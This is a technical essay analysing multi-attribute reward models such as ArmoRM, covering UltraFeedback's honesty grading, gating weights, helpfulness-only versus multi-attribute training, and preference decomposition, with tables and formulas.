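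### What UltraFeedback's raters graded as honesty

Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the honesty of UltraFeedback's answers by whether each answer's confidence matched its correctness. In everyday use, honesty means saying what one believes, which GPT-4 couldn't judge from the text alone.

Argilla's distilabel software library includes a version of Cui and colleagues' rating prompts. The honesty scale gives 1 to a confident but entirely wrong answer, 3 to a refusal or an "I don't know", 4 to a correct but hesitant answer, and 5 to a correct and confident one. An answer with mistakes can get 5 if it flags them precisely. An answer that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident. The truthfulness scale runs from 1 for a completely invented answer to 5 for one with no false, unsupported or contradictory claims. The helpfulness scale starts at "severely incorrect", requires an accurate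 answer for a 3, and gives 4 or 5 to accurate answers with more detail.

Applying these scales to four kinds of answer gives roughly the following grades.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, detailed and confident | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct, brief and hesitant | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | no clear grade | 5 | 3 |
| Detailed, confident and entirely wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

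All three grades agree about the first and last answers. They differ only when an answer is brief, hesitant or a refusal. Cui and colleagues made such answers more common by varying the instructions they gave the writing models, sometimes asking for phrases such as "I guess" or for confidence stated as a percentage. This gave the honesty head examples of hedging to learn from, but hedging is easy to recognise without knowing whether an answer is true.

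The UltraFeedback paper reports no correlations between the grades, but Tsoi and Dönmez give correlations for helpfulness of 0.64 with honesty and 0.62 with truthfulness. Helpfulness therefore accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance in honesty and 38 per cent in truthfulness. The remaining variance includes GPT-4's random errors as well as real differences. Given these two figures, the correlation between honesty and truthfulness could be anywhere from −0.21 to 1. If those two grades had nothing in common except helpfulness, it would be $0.64 \times 0.62$, or 0.40. A much higher figure in the public data would suggest a separate factor for factual accuracy.

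Cui and colleagues also compared the average grades of the 17 models that wrote the answers. Better models generally did better on all four aspects, but the Llama 2 chat models got higher grades for honesty. So the grades contain some information about honesty beyond general ability.

### Can the honesty head detect a fluent false answer?

ArmoRM's honesty head can detect a fluent falsehood only if GPT-4 graded such answers correctly. Some of UltraFeedback's questions come from datasets with reference answers, which made grading easier, but many do not. When GPT-4 misses an error, it gives a confident false answer a 5 for honesty, and the head learns to reward such answers. Cui and colleagues found signs of this weakness when they used GPT-4 to compare answers to reasoning tasks. GPT-4 seemed to underrate their model, while the human annotators' verdicts were close to an expert's check of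 which answers were correct.

Fluency alone may not mislead AI raters much. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) compared AI and human ratings of truthfulness. The AI ratings correlated at 0.20 with comprehensibility and 0.92 with accuracy, while the human ratings correlated at 0.32 and 0.71. A high correlation between truthfulness and accuracy doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because a rater can misjudge both.

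Accurate grades would not be enough either. Wang and colleagues froze ArmoRM's network, so the head can use only what the hidden states already contain. If the network has never learned a fact, its hidden states may look the same for true and false statements about that fact.

Suppose 70 of 100 fluent, confident answers are true and have an honesty grade of 5, and the other 30 are false and have a grade of 1. The hidden states reveal the error in 12 of the false answers. The other 18 look the same as the true ones, so the prediction with the smallest squared error for all 88 is

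$$\frac{70 \times 5 + 18 \times 1}{88} = 4.2$$

The head would then give 18 of the 30 false answers the same high score as the true ones, even though every grade it was trained on was right. Its scores would still correlate with the honesty grades, because it would score the other 12 lower. Undetected errors like these in the answers could help explain why ArmoRM's honesty and truthfulness scores correlate more strongly with helpfulness than the grades do, although the removal of GPT-4's random grading errors could too.

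Pairs of responses that are identical except that one gets a single fact wrong could distinguish these explanations. The test should include facts that Llama 3 8B gets right when asked directly and facts that it gets wrong. If the error lowered the honesty and truthfulness scores more than the helpfulness score on facts the model gets right, those two heads would be measuring something other than helpfulness. If the honesty and truthfulness scores hardly changed on facts the model gets wrong, the heads wouldn't help catch false answers about those facts.

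## What do ArmoRM's gating weights reveal?

ArmoRM ranks answers noticeably better when its weights change from prompt to prompt than when they stay fixed. That could not happen if its nineteen heads all produced versions of one quality score. But the individual weights are hard to interpret, because a head can have a large weight and no effect on the ranking, and weight can shift between two similar heads with little change in the result.

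### How the gating network works

The gating network reads the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the answer. Its input is the hidden state at the prompt's last token, which the language model computes anyway on its way to the answer. Wang and colleagues gave it three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6.3 million parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the nineteen heads have. It produces a number $z_i$ for each head, and a softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

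$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights are always positive and add up to 1.

The training data came to about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with UltraFeedback supplying a third of them. Wang and colleagues froze the language model and the heads and trained only the gating network, using a Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward $R$:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

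The multiplier $\beta$ starts at 100 and changes during training. ArmoRM needs it because its rewards differ little between answers. With equal weights on all the heads, *reward-lens* measured average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10. A gap of 0.02 would give the better answer a probability of only 0.505 without a multiplier, compared with 0.88 with a multiplier of 100.

Both answers to a prompt get the same weights, so ArmoRM compares them along a single direction in the space of hidden states. The length penalty changes each head direction from $w_i$ to $w_i - \lambda_i w_v$, where $w_v$ is the verbosity head. The effective direction for prompt $x$ is the weighted sum

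$$u(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i w_v)$$

and the difference in reward between two answers with hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$R(y_1) - R(y_2) = u(x) \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to an ordinary reward model with one linear head. The gating network gives each prompt a different head.

### Similar heads can exchange weight

If two heads with gating weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ always gave the same score $s$ to an answer, they would contribute $(g_1 + g_2)\,s$ to its reward. The reward would depend only on the sum of their weights, however it was split between them.

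Helpfulness and correctness come close to this, with a correlation of 0.94 in the audit *do reward models encode what their labels claim*. Suppose the two scores have equal variances, and compare a reward with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness with one that reverses those weights. The two rewards correlate at

$$\frac{2(0.8)(0.2) + 0.94\,(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 2(0.8)(0.2)(0.94)} = 0.98$$

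If the differences between answers are normally distributed with a mean of zero, two rewards that correlate at $r$ rank a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of pairs in opposite orders. Here that share is only about 7 per cent, even though someone reading the weights would conclude that the first reward is mainly about helpfulness and the second mainly about correctness.

Preference data also provide little information about how the weight should be divided between the two heads. The sum of the two scores has a variance of 3.88 and their difference a variance of 0.12, so a regression estimates the sum of the weights about 5.7 times as precisely as the difference between them. Retraining the gating network from a different random start could therefore shift considerable weight from one head to the other without changing accuracy much.

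The fixed weights that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA chose for RewardBench may be an example of this. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't affect the ranking, so the weights in the table are scaled to give correctness a weight of 1.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
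| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.41 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.45 |

Four of the five weights are similar in the two models, but the weight on helpfulness is half as large in the larger model. Helpfulness nearly duplicates correctness, so its weight should be the hardest for the search to determine, and the gap doesn't show that helpfulness matters less in the larger model. The models themselves also differ, so the comparison only suggests that this overlap explains the gap.

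A later model, LxzGordon's URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, uses a gating layer like ArmoRM's instead of NVIDIA's fixed weights. The layer combines the same five attributes as NVIDIA's weights, so its weights on helpfulness and correctness probably have the same problem.

### Scores on different scales

A weight also depends on how much its score varies. All grades for ArmoRM were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which equalises their range but not their spread.

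An attribute's effect on the reward depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. NVIDIA's training formula, for example, is 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. In the HelpSteer2 grades, helpfulness and correctness each have a standard deviation of 1.27, while coherence has one of 0.65. Raising helpfulness by one standard deviation therefore adds 0.83 to the reward, compared with 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence. Coherence has 24 per cent of the total weight but only 14 per cent of the combined effect of these three increases.

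The formula also differs less from a single score than its three terms suggest. Applied to the human grades, it has a correlation of at least 0.96 with helpfulness alone. (The exact value depends on the correlation between correctness and coherence, which NVIDIA did not publish, but the published correlations limit it to between 0.18 and 0.76.)

### A large weight can sit on an idle head

Requiring the gating weights to add up to 1 creates a less obvious problem. When people's choices on a prompt are hard to predict, the loss favours a small gap in reward between the two answers, because it penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The multiplier $\beta$ is the same for every prompt, so the gating network can shrink the gap only by moving weight between heads, for example to heads that score both answers about equally.

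Suppose the two answers to one kind of prompt usually differ by 0.05 in helpfulness, and people choose the more helpful one 73 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.73, which requires $\beta$ times the reward gap to equal 1. With $\beta$ at 100, the gap should be 0.01, so helpfulness should have a weight of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 can go to any head whose score is the same for both answers, so helpfulness can determine every choice with only a fifth of the weight.

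### The weights that ArmoRM's builders have published

ArmoRM's model card gives real weights for one prompt, the request for synonyms of "beautiful". It lists the three largest coefficients after the length correction:

| Objective | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.20 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 0.08 |

The negative coefficient on verbosity comes from the length penalty. The first row is more surprising because ArmoRM learned its code complexity score only from answers to programming tasks, and this prompt is not about programming.

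The code complexity head may receive weight on this prompt for at least three reasons. It may have little effect here and hold weight that the network had to put somewhere. It scores every text, so it may measure something useful in ordinary prose that its name doesn't describe. Or it may resemble another head closely enough to take over some of that head's weight. Scoring several answers to the prompt would help to decide between these explanations. If the code complexity score barely changed, the first would be right.

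The other weights for this prompt must be fairly even. If the network put no weight on verbosity, the remaining sixteen objectives average 0.045 each, compared with 0.053 if all nineteen were weighted equally. The top three objectives therefore account for less than half of the total weight.

Wang and colleagues wanted the safety score to have a large weight on prompts that could easily draw unsafe answers and a small one on maths problems. Their paper doesn't report measured weights for either kind of prompt, but the weights would be easy to measure. The gating network doesn't take answers as input, so a researcher could run it on a few thousand prompts of each kind and compare the average weights.

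Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because five of the ten datasets used to train the gating network also supplied grades for the heads. The network may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles and to favour the heads fitted to that dataset. A high weight on the code heads for programming prompts could mean that code quality matters for those prompts, or only that those heads fit their own training data best.

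### Better ways to read the model

The contribution of each head to a particular choice is more informative than its weight. For two answers to the same prompt, it is

$$c_i = g_i(x)\,\big[r_i'(y_1) - r_i'(y_2)\big]$$

where $r_i'$ is the score after the length correction. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in reward. In this made-up example, three heads share all the weight:

| Head | Weight | Difference in score | Contribution |
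|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Correctness accounts for two thirds of the difference in reward, even though it has the smallest weight. Safety has 40 per cent of the weight but adds nothing to the difference, because both answers are equally safe.

Contributions correct for differences in scale and for idle heads, but not for duplicate heads. If helpfulness and correctness nearly always agree, how credit is split between them is still arbitrary. It would be safer to add up the contributions of strongly correlated heads and report one figure for the group.

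To find out whether the gating network really treats two kinds of prompt differently, a researcher could measure how far the effective direction turns between them. The plain angle would exaggerate the change. ArmoRM's heads are nearly perpendicular, so moving all the weight from one head to another turns the direction by about 90 degrees. But if the scores of those two heads correlate at 0.94, the ranking changes for only 11 per cent of pairs. A better measure is the correlation between the rewards that two prompts' directions would give to the same answers:

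$$\rho(x, x') = \frac{u(x)^{\top} S_{\text{within}}\, u(x')}{\sqrt{\big(u(x)^{\top} S_{\text{within}}\, u(x)\big)\big(u(x')^{\top} S_{\text{within}}\, u(x')\big)}}$$

Here $S_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of hidden states among answers to the same prompt. One can run the same test without matrices by scoring the answers to a maths problem with the weights for a chat prompt and counting how often their order changes. If the order rarely changes, the weights for the two prompts may imply the same preferences even if they look very different.

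### How much the gating network improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared the gating network with fixed weights learned from the same preference pairs. Both versions use the same heads and length correction, so they differ only in whether the weights can depend on the prompt. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent and includes the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen network.

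| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older datasets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM beats the model it was built from by 5.4 points, and 4.1 of those come from the gating network. The other 1.3 must come from the data and the method used to find the linear head's direction. Having more scores can't explain them, because a fixed weighted sum of linear heads is itself a single linear head on the same hidden states. A different kind of Llama 3 8B model, which reads both answers together and predicts the preferred one, scored 85.7, slightly more than ArmoRM with fixed weights.

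On Chat Hard, the gating network raised accuracy by 14.5 points. The versions with and without it must therefore have ranked at least 14.5 per cent of those pairs differently, even though both used the same nineteen scores. If every score rose and fell with one underlying quality, no positive weights could have changed the order of any pair. So at least some of the scores carry different information, and the difference helps predict which answer is better.

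The improvement from gating may have little to do with the attributes' names. The fixed version has only nineteen adjustable weights, while the gating network has millions of parameters and can weight the attributes differently for each prompt. A good control would train nineteen unnamed heads together with a gating network on the same preference pairs. If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from adapting to the prompt rather than from separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and so on. Part of the gain could also come from the length penalty, since its size varies with the gating weights.

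Wang and colleagues didn't test equal weights, which would have shown how much even the fixed weights matter.

### Equal, random and entropy-based weights

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did test equal weights, on reward models with one head for each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Llama 3 70B graded the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on every rule, and the heads learned to predict those grades. The researchers then combined the same heads in different ways and measured accuracy on RewardBench's safety category. They repeated most of the comparison with FsfairX, the model ArmoRM was built on.

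| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

On Llama 3.1, a trained gating network beat equal weights by only half a point and random weights by less than two points. On FsfairX, random weights did better than equal ones. We would expect these results if the scores mostly agree, since changing the weights would then change few rankings. Such agreement is less surprising here than it would be for ArmoRM, because all ten rules concern safety.

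ENCORE itself uses fixed weights, but doesn't learn them from preferences. It gives less weight to rules whose grades have high entropy, meaning that they spread evenly over the scale. If $p_z$ is the share of answers with grade $z$ on rule $k$, the entropy and the weight are

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 2. A rule that gives 90 per cent of answers the top grade and the rest the bottom grade has an entropy of 0.33. A rule that uses five grades equally often has an entropy of 1.61 and gets about half as much weight.

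Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They suggest that grades spread evenly over the scale resemble random guessing.

That can't hold in general. A rule that gives every answer the same grade has zero entropy, so ENCORE would give it the largest possible weight, though it could never affect a ranking. A rule for a property that varies from answer to answer would get less weight because its grades vary, even though that variation is what makes it informative. Li and colleagues also prove that training would leave almost no weight on a rule that doesn't favour the better answers. But their proof depends on the rule being uninformative, and entropy is only a rough sign of that.

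ENCORE's advantage is also modest. Most of its 3-point lead over equal weights on Llama 3.1 comes from one of the five test sets in the category, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent. On FsfairX, its lead over random weights is 2.5 points, slightly less than the 2.9-point gap between random and equal weights.

Li and colleagues prefer fixed weights partly because they find gating networks hard to interpret, and it is hard to tell why a gating network produces particular weights. But ENCORE's fixed weights have the same ambiguity as ArmoRM's, because a large weight may belong to a rule that duplicates others or never changes a decision.

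### Why prompt-specific weights help in some cases and not others

Two other studies found little benefit from adjusting weights to the prompt. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a reward with several dimensions to train AI agents to behave safely. Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than weights that a judge model wrote for each task, and the agents' usefulness differed by at most one point. *CARINOX* (2025) combines four reward models to generate images. Weighting each model by how well it matched human preferences for the type of prompt made only a marginal difference compared with equal weights.

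The *CARINOX* test was mild because its formula keeps the weights close together. For example, if the four models' scores correlated with human preferences at 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, their weights would be 1.25, 1, 1 and 0.75.

ArmoRM may have gained more because its prompts are more varied. *RUBAS* and *ENCORE* both concentrate on safety, where similar criteria apply to most prompts. ArmoRM judges chat, code, mathematics and dangerous requests, and the criteria for a good answer differ much more across these. Its results partly fit this explanation, since the gating network added only 2.0 points on safety but 4.8 on reasoning.

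The gain on Chat Hard fits less well. Many of its prompts are ordinary instructions, and the difficulty lies in the answers, which the gating network doesn't take as input. To find which scores made the difference, one could calculate each head's contribution on the Chat Hard pairs that the two versions of ArmoRM rank differently.

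## Do several scores predict preferences better than one?

On RewardBench, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone does as well as one trained on five attributes. Extra attributes can still help as additional training signal for a network that outputs one score, or when their weights change with the prompt or the person.

### Helpfulness alone against all five attributes

The cleanest comparison is in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the HelpSteer2 answers. One learned to predict all five grades, the other only helpfulness. The table gives their RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

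| Category | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

The overall gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that helpfulness alone is better, because each overall score has a sampling error of about half a point. The helpfulness-only model's 2.2-point lead on Chat amounts to eight of 358 pairs, and the five-attribute model's lead on Chat Hard amounts to six of 456. Minor choices in the same study changed scores by similar amounts. For a related model, skipping one filter for annotator disagreement lowered the score by 1.0 points, and removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench lowered it by 0.4.

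The set-up also favoured the five-attribute model. Wang and colleagues chose its fixed weights using RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This allows about four million combinations, including some that put all the weight on helpfulness. The other four scores gave no overall advantage even with weights tuned on the benchmark.

A fixed weighted sum of linear heads is one linear head, so the comparison mainly tests whether training on the other four grades improves the network. On this evidence it doesn't, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model with about 20,000 graded answers.

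#### How much of people's choices helpfulness explains

After grading the two answers to each prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators also chose one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better than the other. These preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. The same annotators gave both judgements in one sitting, so a mistaken impression of an answer could affect both its grade and the preference. The correlation with a different group's preferences would probably be lower.

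About 27 per cent of pairs had tied helpfulness grades, and in 45.5 per cent of those ties the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. So in roughly 12 per cent of all pairs, annotators had a preference that the grades could not predict.

Other attributes could matter in those ties. The guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter answer if two were equal in every other way. Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify the annotators' written reasons, and it found that 78 per cent discussed helpfulness, 61 per cent correctness, 30 per cent coherence, 24 per cent verbosity and 8 per cent complexity. The data are public, so anyone could check whether verbosity or coherence grades predict the choices in tied pairs. A trained helpfulness head might also predict some of those choices, because its scores are continuous and can separate two answers with the same grade.

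#### What RewardBench leaves out

RewardBench doesn't test whether a reward model's scores can show a user that an answer is accurate but badly organised. It also doesn't test whether a score suits people with unusual tastes or stays reliable once a language model is trained against it. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests six dimensions of preference separately. A reward model could do well on RewardBench and still be weak on one of these dimensions.

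The result also depends on whose preferences the benchmark uses. NVIDIA's best single-score model came within 2.2 points of a Skywork model on the parts of Chat Hard where humans judged which response was better, but trailed by 11 to 19 points on the parts GPT-4 judged. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

Newer models with several scores don't offer as clean a comparison. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang and colleagues average five heads with equal weights. Their 8B model was right on 64.4 per cent of 1,000 human-preference pairs, against 56.5 per cent for the best single-score model of similar size, but that lead could come from the base model or the data as easily as from the five heads. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model on ArmoRM's nineteen attributes and another on preference pairs, both using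 the frozen network of the model ArmoRM was built from. But the two models learned from different answers, the first from 569,000 graded examples and the second from 273,000 pairs.

### Training on preferences and attributes together

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for using several attributes. They train a preference head and several attribute heads simultaneously on one network.

Part of their argument concerns covariance. In a simplified version with squared errors, the best preference head $w_S$ and attribute heads $W_M$ are

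$$w_S = \Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S \qquad\qquad W_M = \Sigma_M^{-1} C_M$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers, and $\Sigma_S$ describes how those differences vary. $\Sigma_M$ describes how the hidden states of graded answers vary, and $C_M$ contains their covariances with the grades. Zhang and colleagues split each attribute head into a part aligned with the preference head and a remainder. Their guarantee about the average attribute score comes from the aligned parts, and the remainders determine how loose it is.

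A further theorem concerns accuracy. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Let $g_0(y_i)$ be the gradient of the preference score for answer $y_i$ with respect to the network's parameters, $g_k(y_i)$ the gradient of attribute $k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ the error variance of that attribute's grades. With $n$ answers, the attributes add this much information in the direction of the preference gradient:

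$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_0(y_i)\cdot g_k(y_i)\big)^2$$

More information makes the parameters less variable from one training set to another, which reduces the error in the preference score.

In this formula, attributes contribute more when they overlap with preference. An attribute whose gradient is perpendicular to the preference gradient adds no information in that direction. A second, equally noisy set of grades for overall quality would double the information and halve the variance. So the theorem explains why more supervision of one general factor would help, but the benefit doesn't depend on the attributes being distinct. The theorem also adds up the attributes as if their errors were unrelated, whereas the errors in HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness grades overlap.

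#### Results outside the training distribution

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models from Google's Gemma 2B on preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. One of them, the joint model, also learned from HelpSteer2's five grades. They tested both models on new Unified-Feedback pairs and on two outside sets, MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The joint model used only its preference head to rank answers. Accuracy is in per cent.

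| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Joint | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Joint | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Joint training helped in every comparison, but the gain was not always larger on unfamiliar data. It was about four points on Unified-Feedback, seven to ten on HHH-Alignment and two to four on MT-Bench. With 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 73.7 on MT-Bench, slightly more than the joint model.

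#### Distinct attributes or more supervision?

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the joint model was also trained on HelpSteer2's graded answers, so some of the gain may come from more data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained both models on the same UltraFeedback answers, with the preferences derived from the grades. Joint training raised the RewardBench score of a Llama 3.2 3B model's preference head from 52.9 to 56.4. Almost all of this gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 36.7 per cent, well below chance, to 49.6 per cent, about chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about reward models that work well.

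A better control would repeat the joint training with helpfulness as the only attribute. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a similar experiment. NVIDIA's researchers trained Bradley-Terry models starting from either the original language model or the reward model that had already been trained on helpfulness grades. They tried three versions of the loss, two of which account for how strongly annotators preferred an answer.

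| Bradley-Terry loss | Without helpfulness grades first | With helpfulness grades first |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin for strong preferences | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| With more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Grades and choices therefore complement each other even with only one attribute. This result came from sequential training of a model much larger than Gemma 2B, so distinct attributes may still have helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But more supervision of one factor could explain their gains even if distinct attributes didn't help.

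The attribute scores also added little when the joint model was used to train a language model or select its best answer. The preference head alone did about as well as an average of all the heads. Averaging separately trained attribute and Bradley-Terry models gave worse results than the Bradley-Terry model alone when selecting the best of many answers.

### Finding several scores in people's choices

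Attributes don't have to come from annotators. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extracted many scores from ordinary preference pairs. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models, and build it in four steps:

1. A frozen network computes the hidden states of both answers in each of 550,000 preference pairs.
2. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen answer's to get a difference vector $z$.
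3. They run principal component analysis on these differences and use each component as the weight vector of a linear head.
4. For a new user, they compute the Bradley-Terry loss $L_i$ of each head on a few of that user's choices, and give the head the weight $k_i = e^{-L_i}/\sum_j e^{-L_j}$.

The third step uses little information about what people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$ but leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged, so if the differences are not centred first, the components are the same whichever answers people preferred. The components describe how answers to one prompt differ inside the network, and people's choices only help decide which differences count as improvements.

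Luo and colleagues try to derive a link between the components and preference. They centre the differences, approximate the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, and find that the best head $w$ satisfies $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large weights. That would make $w$ a principal component. But the constant $c$ in their approximation is −1/4, which makes $2\lambda/c$ negative. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$, and the support for the method has to come from its results rather than this derivation.

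#### What the components captured

On RewardBench, the first component did about as well as a head trained on the preferences. It scored 0.735 with a Gemma 2B reward model and 0.869 with a Llama 3 8B one, while the trained heads scored 0.733 and 0.862. So the direction in which answers differed most was close to the direction of general preference, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But both networks were already reward models, and Bradley-Terry training may have stretched their hidden states along that direction.

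Later components captured more specialised tastes. Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 components on five preference categories from a personalisation benchmark, each with more than 80 pairs. The table gives accuracies for the Gemma model. The "combined" columns use weights fitted to five example choices from each category.

| Category | Trained single head | Best single component | Components combined | Random heads combined |
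|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.789 | 0.713 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.782 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.953 | 0.920 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.907 |
| Overall | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.848 |

Picking the best of 100 components on the test pairs inflates the scores in the "best single component" column. With 80 pairs, the best of 100 components guessing at random would score about 0.65. The scores for humour and user-friendliness are far above that, so those components did capture something about these preferences.

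The components don't correspond neatly to named attributes. One component was the best for both humour and user-friendliness, and another was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Some tastes also conflicted. The weights that suited scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with those for storytelling, while the weights for storytelling and humour correlated at about 0.87.

#### How much came from combining them

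Combining the components raised overall accuracy from 0.714 to 0.900, while heads with random weights raised it to 0.848, which is 72 per cent of that gain. On RewardBench, with 15 example pairs from each category, the components raised accuracy from 0.733 to 0.814, and random heads raised it to 0.787, about two thirds of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from fitting the weights to each category, and a smaller part came from choosing good directions.

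The single head used the same weights for humour and scientific rigour, whereas the combined models were adapted to each category using examples of its preferences. The "users" were also categories of preference, not people. The gains are still evidence that one fixed score can't represent all these tastes, even if it predicts average choices well.

The advantage was smaller with a better reward model. On RewardBench, combining components raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.871 to 0.885, but the standard deviation across different draws of example pairs was 0.012. On the personalisation benchmark, the gain was still large, from 0.844 to 0.931.

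### Giving the directions names

Luo and colleagues did not check what each component measured. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name the dimensions first and then look for matching directions in a text-embedding model. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films, and judges which option in a pair has more of each. A Bradley-Terry model turns those judgements into scores, and a regression finds the direction that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

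The named directions captured 14 to 17 per cent of the variance among moral dilemmas, films and wines, roughly half of what the same number of principal components could capture. For language models' responses, they captured only 6 per cent, which is 14 per cent of the about 43 per cent that fifteen principal components could capture. Most of that 43 per cent lay in directions that the named reasons for preferring a response missed.

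This result may not count against named attributes, because the measure mixes preference with subject matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues drew two responses independently from the whole collection, so the two could differ mainly because they answered different questions. A direction that separates recipes from computer code may capture a lot of variance and still be useless for ranking two recipes. Comparing responses to the same prompt would be a fairer test.

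Two experiments with 450 and 449 people tested whether named dimensions help to predict choices about moral dilemmas and films. A model restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random directions. Letting people correct what the model said about their tastes could improve accuracy further. When each person has made only a few choices, 10 weights are much easier to estimate than the embedding's 4,096. Named dimensions can therefore help in learning an individual's preferences even if one score is enough for the average person.

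### Redundant criteria in rubrics

Rubrics raise the question of redundancy more directly, because a judge may apply twenty criteria that partly repeat one another. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a limit on how often a weighted vote of such criteria picks the wrong answer. Let $\mu$ hold each criterion's average tendency to favour the better answer, $\Sigma$ the covariance of their errors, and $w$ their weights. Under some assumptions about the errors,

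$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

Suppose $m$ criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and every pair of errors correlates at $\rho$. With equal weights, the exponent is as large as it would be for this many independent criteria:

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty criteria whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth only three independent ones, and no number of additional criteria could raise this above 3.3.

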